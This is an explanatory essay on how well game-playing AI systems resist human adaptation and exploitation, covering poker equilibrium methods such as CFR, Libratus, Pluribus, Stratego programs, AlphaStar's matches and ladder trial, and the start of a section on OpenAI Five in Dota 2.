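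Practice should help people against bots that give odds. The bots are available at any hour, a player can repeat the same opening, and the sensible plan is well known: trade pieces, keep the king safe and save time for difficult moments. But the casual games on Lichess are poor evidence of whether people improve, because stronger players tend to choose smaller odds, many visitors play only a few games, and players may give up when they do badly. A better test would follow the same people through a few hundred games at one time control, against an unchanged version of the bot. There is also less to learn here than with Rybka's avoidance of draws or KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups, since a player can't memorize one flaw that wins every time and has to get better at avoiding mistakes in general.

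Go may be heading the same way. KataGo's handicap mode comes from training games in which one side has more playouts than the other, so the stronger side learns which aggressive moves a weaker opponent will mishandle. Morse understood that the organizers had turned this mode down or off for Shin's match, so KataGo's strange third move in game 1 is hard to explain.

The sponsors plan to hold the match every year. According to Morse, KataGo may next time have handicap mode on and be allowed to calculate during the human's turns, while still giving two stones. Shin told 이데일리 that he would like to try again under less favorable conditions (*"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*, 2026).

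## Poker and Stratego: strategies built to resist exploitation

The odds versions of Leela win by predicting people's mistakes. Developers of poker and Stratego programs have mostly taken the opposite approach, looking for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, even one who knows exactly how it works. If they found a perfect one, human opponents would gain nothing by studying it.

Hidden information makes it harder to resist exploitation. In chess or Go, a player loses nothing by always choosing the same best move in the same position. A poker player who bets heavily only with strong cards loses a great deal, because opponents learn to fold to those bets. The player must also bet heavily with some weak cards, at random, and it is hard to decide how often. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Samuel Sokota, who led the work on a recent Stratego program, says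 that each bluff is worth less the more the opponent expects it.

### A bluff that the opponent can know about

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot. Alice's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and Ben can't tell which. Alice can bet 100 chips or check (decline to bet). If she checks, they compare hands and the winner takes the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 100 chips.

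Alice always bets her winning hands. The table shows her average gain per hand, depending on how often she also bets her losing ones.

| With a losing hand, Alice | Ben always folds | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 100 |
| Bluffs half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always bluffs | 100 | 50 |

Ben can hold Alice to an average of 50 by folding if she never bluffs, or by calling if she always does. But if she tosses a coin to decide whether to bluff each time she has a losing hand, she averages 75 whether he calls, folds or mixes the two. Knowing about the coin wouldn't help him, as long as he can't see how it landed.

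Alice can't guarantee herself more than 75, because Ben can hold her to that by calling half of her bets. So 75 is the value of this game, and both strategies are equilibrium strategies. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value and strategies that guarantee it. If v is the value, σ* an equilibrium strategy and τ any strategy for the opponent, then

u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ

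where u is the average result for the player using σ*. In two-player poker the players swap seats after every hand, so the advantage of position cancels out and v is zero over each pair of hands. A player with an equilibrium strategy therefore can't lose on average, although luck can still produce long losing runs.

This safe strategy doesn't always take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If Ben folds every time, Alice could make 100 by always bluffing, but the coin toss still earns her only 75. An equilibrium strategy gains from some mistakes, such as folding a hand that is sure to win, but not from others. Alice would earn more by changing her strategy to punish Ben's folding, until he noticed and started calling.

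### Counterfactual regret minimization

Real poker has too many situations for anyone to work out these frequencies by hand. Most successful programs use counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. CFR is a form of self-play that keeps a record for every information set, meaning everything one player can see at a given moment: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.

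1. At first, both players choose among the legal actions with equal probability everywhere.
2. At each information set, the program calculates the average result of each action if both sides then continue with their current strategies. It weights this by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead there, as though the player had done everything possible to reach that point. The result is the counterfactual value of the action.
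3. The program subtracts the average value of the player's current strategy at that point. The difference is the action's regret, and the program adds it to a running total.
4. On the next pass, the player chooses each action in proportion to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely again.
5. After many passes, the program takes the average of all the strategies it has used.

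In the example, suppose Ben calls a quarter of the time and Alice bluffs with half of her losing hands. A bluff earns her 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 chips on average and a check earns nothing, so she averages 25 with a losing hand. Before weighting, the regret is +25 for bluffing and −25 for checking, so she will bluff more on the next pass. Calling then becomes profitable for Ben, and once he calls often enough, bluffing loses chips. The current strategies can keep swinging like this, while their averages settle at one half for each player.

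*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains in its background section why minimizing regret leads to equilibrium. Total regret after T passes grows no faster than a constant times √T, so average regret shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this forces the average strategies towards equilibrium. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many passes.

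In limit Texas hold'em, where every bet has a fixed size, the whole game is small enough to treat this way. The Alberta program Cepheus essentially solved the two-player version in 2015. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that its strategy took more than 900 years of processor time to compute and fills 11 terabytes. A perfect opponent would win less than one milli-big-blind (mbb) a hand from it, or a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Practice is therefore close to useless as a way of beating Cepheus. Someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, still too few to distinguish such a small edge from luck with confidence.

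### How programmers shrank no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, so the two-player game has more than 10^160 decision points. Programmers therefore built a smaller game, called an abstraction, ran CFR on it and used the resulting strategy to play the real one. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the size of these abstractions at around 10^14 situations, about as many as the limit game has.

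To save space, the programmers grouped hands of similar strength and potential, and the program played every hand in a group the same way. They also included only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all of a player's chips. When a human bet some other amount, the program had to convert it to one of those sizes.

Translation can lose a program money. Against a bet the size of the pot, a player whose hand wins 35% of the time should call, because calling gains an average of 5% of the pot. Against a bet of twice the pot, the same call loses an average of 25% of the pot. A program that treats the larger bet as the smaller one will keep making that call, and an opponent who discovers this can exploit it by betting twice the pot whenever they have a strong hand.

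Lisý and Bowling devised a test called local best response to measure such weaknesses. The tester knows how likely the program is to take each action with each hand it might hold. After every action, the tester updates the chance that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards, then chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. This strategy is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but it follows the rules of poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

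Lisý and Bowling tested two Alberta programs and the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All four lost more than 3,000 mbb a hand, whereas folding every hand would have lost 750. The top three programs in that competition had finished within 24 mbb a hand of each other, so the tournament results did not reveal weaknesses this large.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that used complete information about the cards but modelled only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Its strategy was close to equilibrium in that smaller game, where a full best response could win only 90 mbb a hand. It was very far from equilibrium in real poker, where the tester won 2,403 mbb a hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds.

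The size of the loss also depended on the attacker's skill. Slumbot, one of the competition entries, lost 763 mbb a hand when the tester could use all 56 sizes from the start, and 3,763 when the tester only checked or called for the first two rounds. Waiting let the tester learn more about Slumbot's cards before committing chips. A human attacker would have a much harder time than either version of the tester, because a person can't see the program's probabilities or update 1,326 of them after every bet.

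### The first matches against professionals

Professional players consider 50 mbb a hand a sizable edge. The table lists the main matches between programs and professionals, with margins shown from the program's side.

| Year | Program | Game | Opponents | Length | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Polaris | Two-player limit | Phil Laak and Ali Eslami | Four sessions | One win, two losses, one draw |
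| 2008 | Polaris | Two-player limit | Team of professionals | Six sessions | Three wins, two losses, one draw |
| 2015 | Claudico | Two-player no-limit | Four specialists | 80,000 hands | −91 mbb a hand |
| 2016 | DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 hands | +492 mbb a hand |
| 2017 | Libratus | Two-player no-limit | Four specialists | 120,000 hands | +147 mbb a hand |
| 2019 | Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 hands | +48 mbb a hand |

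Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. In the Polaris matches, two humans played in separate rooms with the cards reversed, so a strong hand for the human in one room was a strong hand for the program in the other. Adding the two results cancelled much of the luck. Lisý and Bowling call the 2008 match the first meaningful defeat of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, but a win by three sessions to two is weak evidence that the program was better. For limit hold'em, the exploitability of Cepheus is much better evidence than any match.

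Four professionals, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, beat Claudico, a no-limit poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands. Moravčík and colleagues suspect that programs of this type trailed experts because of the information their abstractions discarded. They also note that even with a margin this wide, the match may have been too short to establish which side was better. The margin is still tiny next to the 3,000 mbb that local best response won from similar programs, so either Claudico was much sounder than those programs or the professionals found only a small part of its weaknesses.

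DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built mainly at Alberta, runs CFR each time it has to act instead of storing a complete strategy in advance. Each calculation starts from the actual cards and bets and covers the next part of the hand. Beyond a certain depth, a neural network estimates what each possible hand would be worth to each player. The calculation considers only a few sizes for future bets, but the program never has to translate a bet the opponent has already made into one of those sizes.

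The 33 professionals who played DeepStack in late 2016 came from 17 countries. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished. The researchers used a statistical method to remove the luck of the deal and of DeepStack's own random choices. This cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. With this correction, DeepStack's margin was 486 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, more than 20 standard deviations from zero. It beat 10 of the 11 finishers by statistically significant margins and led the other by an estimated 70 mbb per hand.

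DeepStack randomized its actions, but its strategy was fixed, so its opponents did not have to keep up with a changing program. The players who finished all 3,000 hands lost 394 mbb a hand, less than the group as a whole. They may have been learning, or the players who were losing badly may have quit. The test was also fairly gentle, because the players had registered themselves as professionals, only the top three won prizes, and 3,000 hands is little time to probe a program. The local best response attack provides some reassurance, since it lost more than 350 mbb a hand to DeepStack, but a more sophisticated attack might do better.

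### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, faced opponents who were trying much harder to find its weak points. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Kim and Les returned from the Claudico match, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. The four split $200,000 in prize money according to their results. Each evening they compared notes and agreed on what to try the next day, often unusual bet sizes.

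Libratus beat each of the four professionals and won 147 mbb a hand overall, or $1,766,250 in play money. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb. Their calculation assumed that the hands were independent and the players never changed their strategies, which was not quite true because both sides were adjusting.

The professionals had good reason to test bet sizes. In the first two betting rounds, Libratus relied on a strategy computed in advance and, like older programs, rounded any bet size missing from that strategy to one it included. It included many more sizes than older programs did, but there were still gaps between them. In the last two rounds, Libratus calculated a new strategy for the rest of the hand using the opponent's exact bet.

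Libratus's developers had prepared for this. After each day's play, an algorithm listed the early bets that the professionals had made outside the stored strategy. It ranked them by how often they had come up and how far they were from the nearest stored size, then computed proper responses to the top few, typically about three a day. Libratus then no longer had to round those bets. Chou said the team had high hopes at first, but every weakness they found was gone the next day.

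Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide which part of its own strategy to bring closer to equilibrium, not to learn and exploit their habits. It could directly solve the part of the game that followed a particular bet size, whereas KataGo's developers could only teach a network by example. The professionals' probing also helped Libratus, because the more often they repeated a bet, the more likely Libratus was to repair its response to it.

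The human players' results against Libratus did not improve overall. They won back part of their early losses during the first week but fell further behind later. After 16 days they were down $1,194,402, and they lost another $571,848 in the last four. If the hands were spread evenly across the days, they lost about 124 mbb a hand over the first 16 days and 238 over the last four. The difference has a standard error of about 100 mbb, so Libratus may not have become harder to beat, but a large human improvement late in the match is very unlikely.

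The match doesn't show how much the repairs added to the program's strength, because the same professionals never played it with the repairs turned off. In April 2017 a team in China led by the poker player and investor Alan Du prepared differently to face Lengpudashi, a version of Libratus. The team, which included several engineers, applied game theory to its play and lost by about 220 mbb a hand over 36,000 hands. This match was shorter and the players were less specialized, so the result is weak evidence about whether the best professionals could have done better on a second attempt.

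### Pluribus and the six-player game

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them $1. If everyone chooses at random, each player breaks even on average and no one can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of $1 a round.

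Poker usually has more than two players, and Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for the six-player game. It computed a basic strategy through self-play with a form of CFR, which took eight days on a single 64-core server and cost about $150 at cloud prices. During play it searched ahead, assuming that each opponent might continue with the basic strategy or with one of three variants biased toward folding, calling or raising. This protects against some changes in how people play, but Pluribus lacks the guarantee that holds in two-player games.

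In the main experiment, Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. Each of the 13 professionals had won at least $1 million at poker. In another experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 15.

Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days of the main experiment are weak evidence that the professionals had found no weakness to exploit, though Facebook, where Brown was then working, interpreted them that way. The standard error was 25 mbb over the full 10,000 hands, which makes it about 50 for the difference between the first half and the second, so Pluribus could have lost its entire edge undetected. The match also didn't test collusion, which the rules of poker forbid but which is the most obvious way for several opponents to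 beat an equilibrium player. Pluribus was probably better than the professionals under these conditions, but it is unknown how well it would hold up against months of study.

### DeepNash and the problem of Stratego

Stratego has only two players, so the equilibrium guarantee applies in principle, but the game is too large for the methods that worked in poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent tries to capture. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it meets an opposing piece. The players then reveal both pieces and usually remove the weaker one. A player has about 10^66 possible starting arrangements, compared with roughly a thousand pairs of cards in poker, and a game can last hundreds of moves.

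DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned to play through self-play, without search and without human games. Its training method deals with a common problem in self-play, where one copy learns to beat the other's current strategy, the other adjusts, and the two go around in circles. The method adds a charge for moving away from a reference strategy. When a player chooses action a, its modified reward is

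r − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where r is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the probability of the action under the current strategy, π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference strategy and η sets the size of the charge. The opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. With the charge in place, learning settles on one strategy instead of circling. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, the sequence provably approaches an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues could not measure how close DeepNash came in full Stratego, because finding a best response to it was too expensive.

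Human adaptation helped improve DeepNash during its development. From June 2021, three-time world champion Vincent de Boer helped the team test successive versions, and the team used the weaknesses he found to improve the next one. DeepNash then played 50 ranked games over two weeks in April 2022 on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. It won 42 and reached third place in both the annual and all-time rankings, which makes it an expert player but not a superhuman one.

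DeepNash gave its opponents few patterns to learn. It can produce billions of different starting arrangements, and it occasionally leaves its flag without the usual bombs protecting it, which makes the flag harder to find in other games too. In one game it chased the opponent's high-ranking piece with a low-ranking scout, as though the scout were its strongest piece. The opponent tried to trap the scout with a spy, the only piece that can capture the strongest one by attacking it, and lost the spy.

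DeepNash still lost a few games to much weaker programs. Celsius1.1 won 2.1% of 800 games, mostly by capturing pieces early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually failed. Perolat and colleagues point out that even a perfect equilibrium strategy might lose some of these games. The equilibrium guarantee applies to the average result, so losing a game with hidden pieces doesn't necessarily mean DeepNash made a mistake.

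### A Stratego program beyond the top players

Ataraxos is the first program to beat a top Stratego player convincingly. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cost only a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts had cost millions. The work was published in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos combines self-play with search. Before each move, it estimates the likely identities of the opponent's hidden pieces and looks ahead through possible continuations, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026). The newspaper overlooks DeepNash's record on Gravon when it says that humans had won every earlier match.

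Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 85%, which would mean a lead of about 300 Elo points, though with so few games the true lead could easily be anywhere from 170 to 600. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, margins between the best human players are very small because winning requires taking risks.

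The conditions favored adaptation because Ataraxos used the same strategy throughout, and Niemeijer knew he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. If Niemeijer had found a reliable exploit early in the series, he would probably have won more than once. His single win is poor evidence of a weakness, since hidden pieces and necessary gambles should make even a very strong player lose occasionally.

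But 20 games gave Niemeijer little time to find a rare flaw. Human players had used KataGo for years without noticing its trouble with rings. Training towards equilibrium makes Ataraxos harder to exploit, but because it relies on learned approximations, it lacks the near-complete protection that Cepheus has. A program trained only to beat Ataraxos would test it far more severely than Niemeijer could in one series.

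## StarCraft II: AlphaStar against professionals and ladder players

In StarCraft II, as in Stratego, players can't see most of what their opponent is doing, but they act at the same time instead of taking turns. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings, soldiers and research. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts to learn what the other side is building. They also have to run the economy and guard the base while their army fights elsewhere. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player who loses every building loses. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units, and most professionals specialize in one.

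Speed matters more in StarCraft II than in board games. Professionals make several hundred actions a minute, and a player who controls each soldier well can beat a larger army. A computer can give orders faster and more accurately than a person, so DeepMind put limits on its StarCraft program, AlphaStar. AlphaStar's results changed when those limits changed between 2018 and 2019.

### A league of opponents

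The neural networks in the final version of AlphaStar first learned to predict what human players did next in 971,000 recorded games, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). This training alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human games reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. An agent that builds aircraft but uses them badly will lose, so it never learns what aircraft can do.

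Self-play also risks the circling that DeepNash's training method was designed to prevent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the final version, illustrates this with three Protoss units. Immortals, which are heavy ground units, beat the lighter stalkers. Stalkers can shoot down flying void rays, and void rays beat immortals, which can't shoot upwards. An agent that plays only against its latest copy may switch from stalkers to immortals, then to void rays and back to stalkers, each time forgetting how to beat the army it no longer faces.

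DeepMind's solution was to train twelve agents together in a league for 44 days. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as permanent opponents, almost 900 in all. Three main agents, one for each race, were trained to beat every opponent in the league. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, while six league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter could rely on a trick that would fail against most opponents, because its purpose was to make the main agents learn a defense. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and returned the exploiter to the imitation stage to find new weaknesses.

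A main agent played about a third of its games against current main agents. In half of its games, its opponent B came from all the saved players, and the chance of drawing B was proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))^p

where A is the main agent and p sets how strongly the draw favors difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and A beats three saved players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A meets the hardest of them in 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%. If every saved player were equally likely, a main agent would seldom meet an exploit that only one of 900 players used.

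Tests on one map, with Protoss only, support the design. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 of a method that also used saved opponents. But Vinyals and colleagues found that agents' worst win rates against their own earlier versions averaged only 46% with plain self-play, compared with 71% with the other method.

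The league resembles the nine rounds of attack and repair that Tseng and colleagues ran on KataGo, except that the league trained attackers and defenders together throughout. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. This evidence is limited because each exploiter had a fixed amount of training time before it started again, and KataGo's defenses also held until someone trained a new adversary against the finished program. DeepMind published AlphaStar's games and an outline of its code but not the trained agents, so outsiders could not run the same test on AlphaStar.

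### Ten recorded games

An earlier version of AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018. Its league had trained for up to 14 days, only on games between two Protoss players on a single map. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the system beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. TLO was a professional Zerg player using Protoss, his second race, while MaNa was one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

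Each man played five games, each against a different agent. DeepMind drew these agents from the mixture that the rest of the league found hardest to exploit. Mixing strategies is sound play in a game where strategies can beat one another in a cycle, just as mixing bluffs is in poker. But a professional who loses the first game of a match normally learns something for the second, and here those lessons were less useful because the next agent might build a quite different army.

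MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar's biggest advantage was how little he knew about it. When he saw many buildings for basic troops and hardly any advanced technology, he expected an all-out attack within a minute, as he would from a human player. He defended too heavily and let his economy slip. The agents never committed everything to one attack and kept growing their own economies while attacking.

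Five wins in a row are also a small sample. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game would win all five about one time in twenty, so the score against MaNa shows that AlphaStar was probably stronger under these conditions, but not by how much.

### MaNa's transport

MaNa played one more game, live, on 24 January 2019. In the recorded games, AlphaStar received data on every visible unit on the map, whereas a human sees one screen at a time and has to move the view. For the live game, DeepMind trained a new agent that also had to move a camera. It had only seven days of training, but the camera version was rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost as high as agents without a camera.

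AlphaStar began well, damaging MaNa's economy with oracles, which are flying raiders. MaNa then loaded two immortals into a warp prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar brought its whole army home to defend. MaNa lifted the immortals out of reach, waited for the army to leave and dropped them again, and the army came back. A human would probably have left a few stalkers at home or built a phoenix, a fighter that can shoot down transports, but AlphaStar kept building oracles, which can't attack aircraft. While its army walked back and forth, MaNa built a larger force of immortals, which beat the stalkers and won the game.

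*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers three explanations for the loss: the agent couldn't handle the camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had flaws this obvious and MaNa found one. Korzekwa favors the first two. The agent seemed to avoid splitting its army, which might happen if it had trouble keeping track of places it couldn't see. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their league games against the agents that beat MaNa.

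Korzekwa doesn't rule out the third explanation, but he gives it too little weight. An agent learns to deal with a repeated raid only if some league opponent tries one, and nobody has shown that any did. The leaderboard rating came from games against other agents, so it could not reveal a weakness that none of them used. MaNa needed only one game because his opponent was frozen and he could repeat the drop for as long as it worked.

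### Ninety games without a name

DeepMind next put AlphaStar on the ladder, the public ranking system that matches StarCraft players of similar strength. From July 2019, players on the European server could opt in, but they did not know when they were facing the program. All versions now used a camera and could play any race. They could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, counting camera moves. The December agents had been allowed 50, although DeepMind may not have counted actions the same way. TLO, who was by then helping the team and later co-wrote the paper, approved the new limits.

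The final version played 30 games with each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins in 30 games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of active players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. About 90,000 people held a rank on the server, so up to 180 stood higher. TLO had an average rating of 6,336. AlphaStar's Protoss would have had about a 46% chance of beating him, according to the formula that Blizzard, the game's publisher, gave DeepMind. AlphaStar was therefore an excellent player but not a superhuman one. Despite its headline, Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* says that AlphaStar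 could not beat the world's best player.

Anonymity made the trial fairer in one respect, because people who know they are facing a machine may play oddly. But it also kept AlphaStar's opponents from adapting. A player who didn't know that the account belonged to AlphaStar had no reason to try MaNa's transport trick and couldn't ask for a rematch to test an idea. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. By contrast, OpenAI had let the public openly challenge its Dota 2 bots that spring.

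Players began to recognize AlphaStar. Scientific American reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped the trial of a half-trained version after 50 of its planned 60 games with each race, while its rating was still rising, and spread the final version's games over several accounts. These precautions were designed to keep players from recognizing the program, which would have been the first step toward preparing for it.

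### What players saw in the replays

The game saves a replay of every match, and players soon shared replays in which they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. According to Korzekwa, Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, grew suspicious when a losing opponent lifted its buildings into the air and flew workers into his base to fight. After winning, Lowko checked the replay and found that his opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that practically every strong player uses to select units.

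In other replays, AlphaStar made mistakes that skilled people rarely make. It walled itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy unit, and stuck to a failing plan. Players who studied the games also thought it handled air armies badly and lacked ideas in long games. In DeepMind's announcement, MaNa said that as a professional he could still spot some of the final version's weaknesses. David Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

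AlphaStar's training makes this plausible. Vinyals and colleagues penalized agents for straying too far from human play, which kept a wide range of human strategies in the league and prepared AlphaStar for ordinary opponents. A strategy that appeared in neither the human games nor the exploiters' play would still have been new to it.

But seeing a mistake in a replay is easier than causing it on purpose. KataGo's ring error counts as a proven exploit because Kellin Pelrine set it up in game after game. MaNa caused AlphaStar's error several times, but only in one game, against a prototype. Nobody has published a series of games between the final version and a player who knew these weaknesses, so we don't know how often a prepared professional could have beaten it. A player of MaNa's standard might also have beaten it without an exploit.

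### Speed or strategy

DeepMind argued in January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa by making better decisions rather than by acting faster. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. Players and experts immediately began to dispute the result (Synced, 2019).

The averages are misleading because many human actions accomplish nothing. TLO's total included commands that he repeated by holding down a key. Korzekwa found that in the second game against MaNa, MaNa's busiest five seconds, at a rate of 615 actions a minute, came early, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar's busiest five seconds, at a lower rate of 495, came during the battle that probably decided the game, and nearly every action moved a unit or picked a target.

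Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders to the base. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa. On six occasions it stayed above 500 for over five seconds without a misplaced click. DeepMind's limit allowed this because it applied to stretches of five seconds or longer, so an agent could take fewer actions in quiet moments and more in a fight.

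In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar attacked his immortals with stalkers, which should lose that fight, but it surrounded the immortals from three sides and teleported individual stalkers away just before they died. The fight spread over more than one screen, so a person could not have watched all of it at once. MaNa thought unit control was clearly the best part of AlphaStar's game and that its mechanics had won the match.

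Some evidence supports DeepMind's position. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different action limits and found that halving the final limit barely changed their rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411, perhaps because those agents spent their training refining fights instead of learning varied strategies. Even with a tenth of the usual actions, an agent reached 1,145, far above the 603 of the game's built-in "elite" opponent. A good deal of AlphaStar's skill therefore had nothing to do with fast clicking. But all these ratings come from games between programs, which never misclick or lose track of a battle, so they don't show how much extra speed is worth against a person.

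The ladder trial is a better test of how much of AlphaStar's advantage remained under tighter limits. As Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions a minute, a count that excludes most useless repeats, while human players averaged 165. Its highest rate was 587, well below the human maximum of 1,814. It still placed its clicks more consistently than a human can, though TLO thought its control was no longer beyond what a human could achieve in theory. Under these limits, it beat most Grandmaster opponents but no longer looked stronger than a professional like TLO.

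AlphaStar therefore probably beat MaNa through speed and precision, with strategy good enough to get it into battles it could win by controlling its units better. The change from 10–0 to a rating slightly below TLO's does not isolate the effect of speed and precision, because other conditions also changed. The final version had to learn three races and several maps, and its opponents could use the race they knew best, whereas TLO had used his second race in the earlier match. The final version had also trained for longer, which should have helped it.

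### After the ladder

AlphaStar's last large public appearance was at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, on 1 and 2 November 2019. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019) reports that visitors could play it on computers in the hall, with the camera and the 22-action limit in force. *Take That, Humans!* describes visitors lining up to play and losing. Most people at a convention would lose to any Grandmaster, so this adds little to the ladder result. Even a few games there against Serral, whom Korzekwa calls the top player of the time, would be weak evidence, because a professional at a public machine has no time to study the opponent and may not have his own keyboard and mouse. DeepMind published no formal match between the final version and a player of his standard. It considered its StarCraft goal met and ended the work when players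 had only begun to learn AlphaStar's weaknesses.

Other groups have since built StarCraft agents with far less computing power. The developers of StarCraft Commander reported in 2020 that it had beaten top professionals at a live event. ROA-Star, from 2023, changed the league. Each exploiter pursues a chosen strategy, which makes it better at finding weaknesses, and the main agents try to work out the opponent's plan during the game and respond to it. The change to the main agents addresses the failure MaNa exploited, and ROA-Star's developers call the program superhuman. However, professionals at a live event have about as little time to learn as MaNa had in December 2018, and no StarCraft agent appears to have played them openly for months without being changed.

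## Dota 2: OpenAI's bots against professionals and the public

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone challenge its Dota 2 bots openly and asked people to look for weaknesses, whereas AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Before it starts, each player picks a hero, a character with its own abilities, from a pool of more than 100. The teams have bases in opposite corners of the map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and weak, computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Heroes earn gold, mostly by killing creeps and each other, and spend it on items that make them stronger. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes.

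### How the bots learned

OpenAI Five, the program for the full game, uses five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program learned almost entirely from self-play and chooses its actions without search. A hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so a single reward at the end would give the network little to learn from. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for things like gaining gold and destroying towers.

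The current version played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against saved earlier versions. Each saved version i had a score q_i, and the chance of meeting it was proportional to

e^(q_i)

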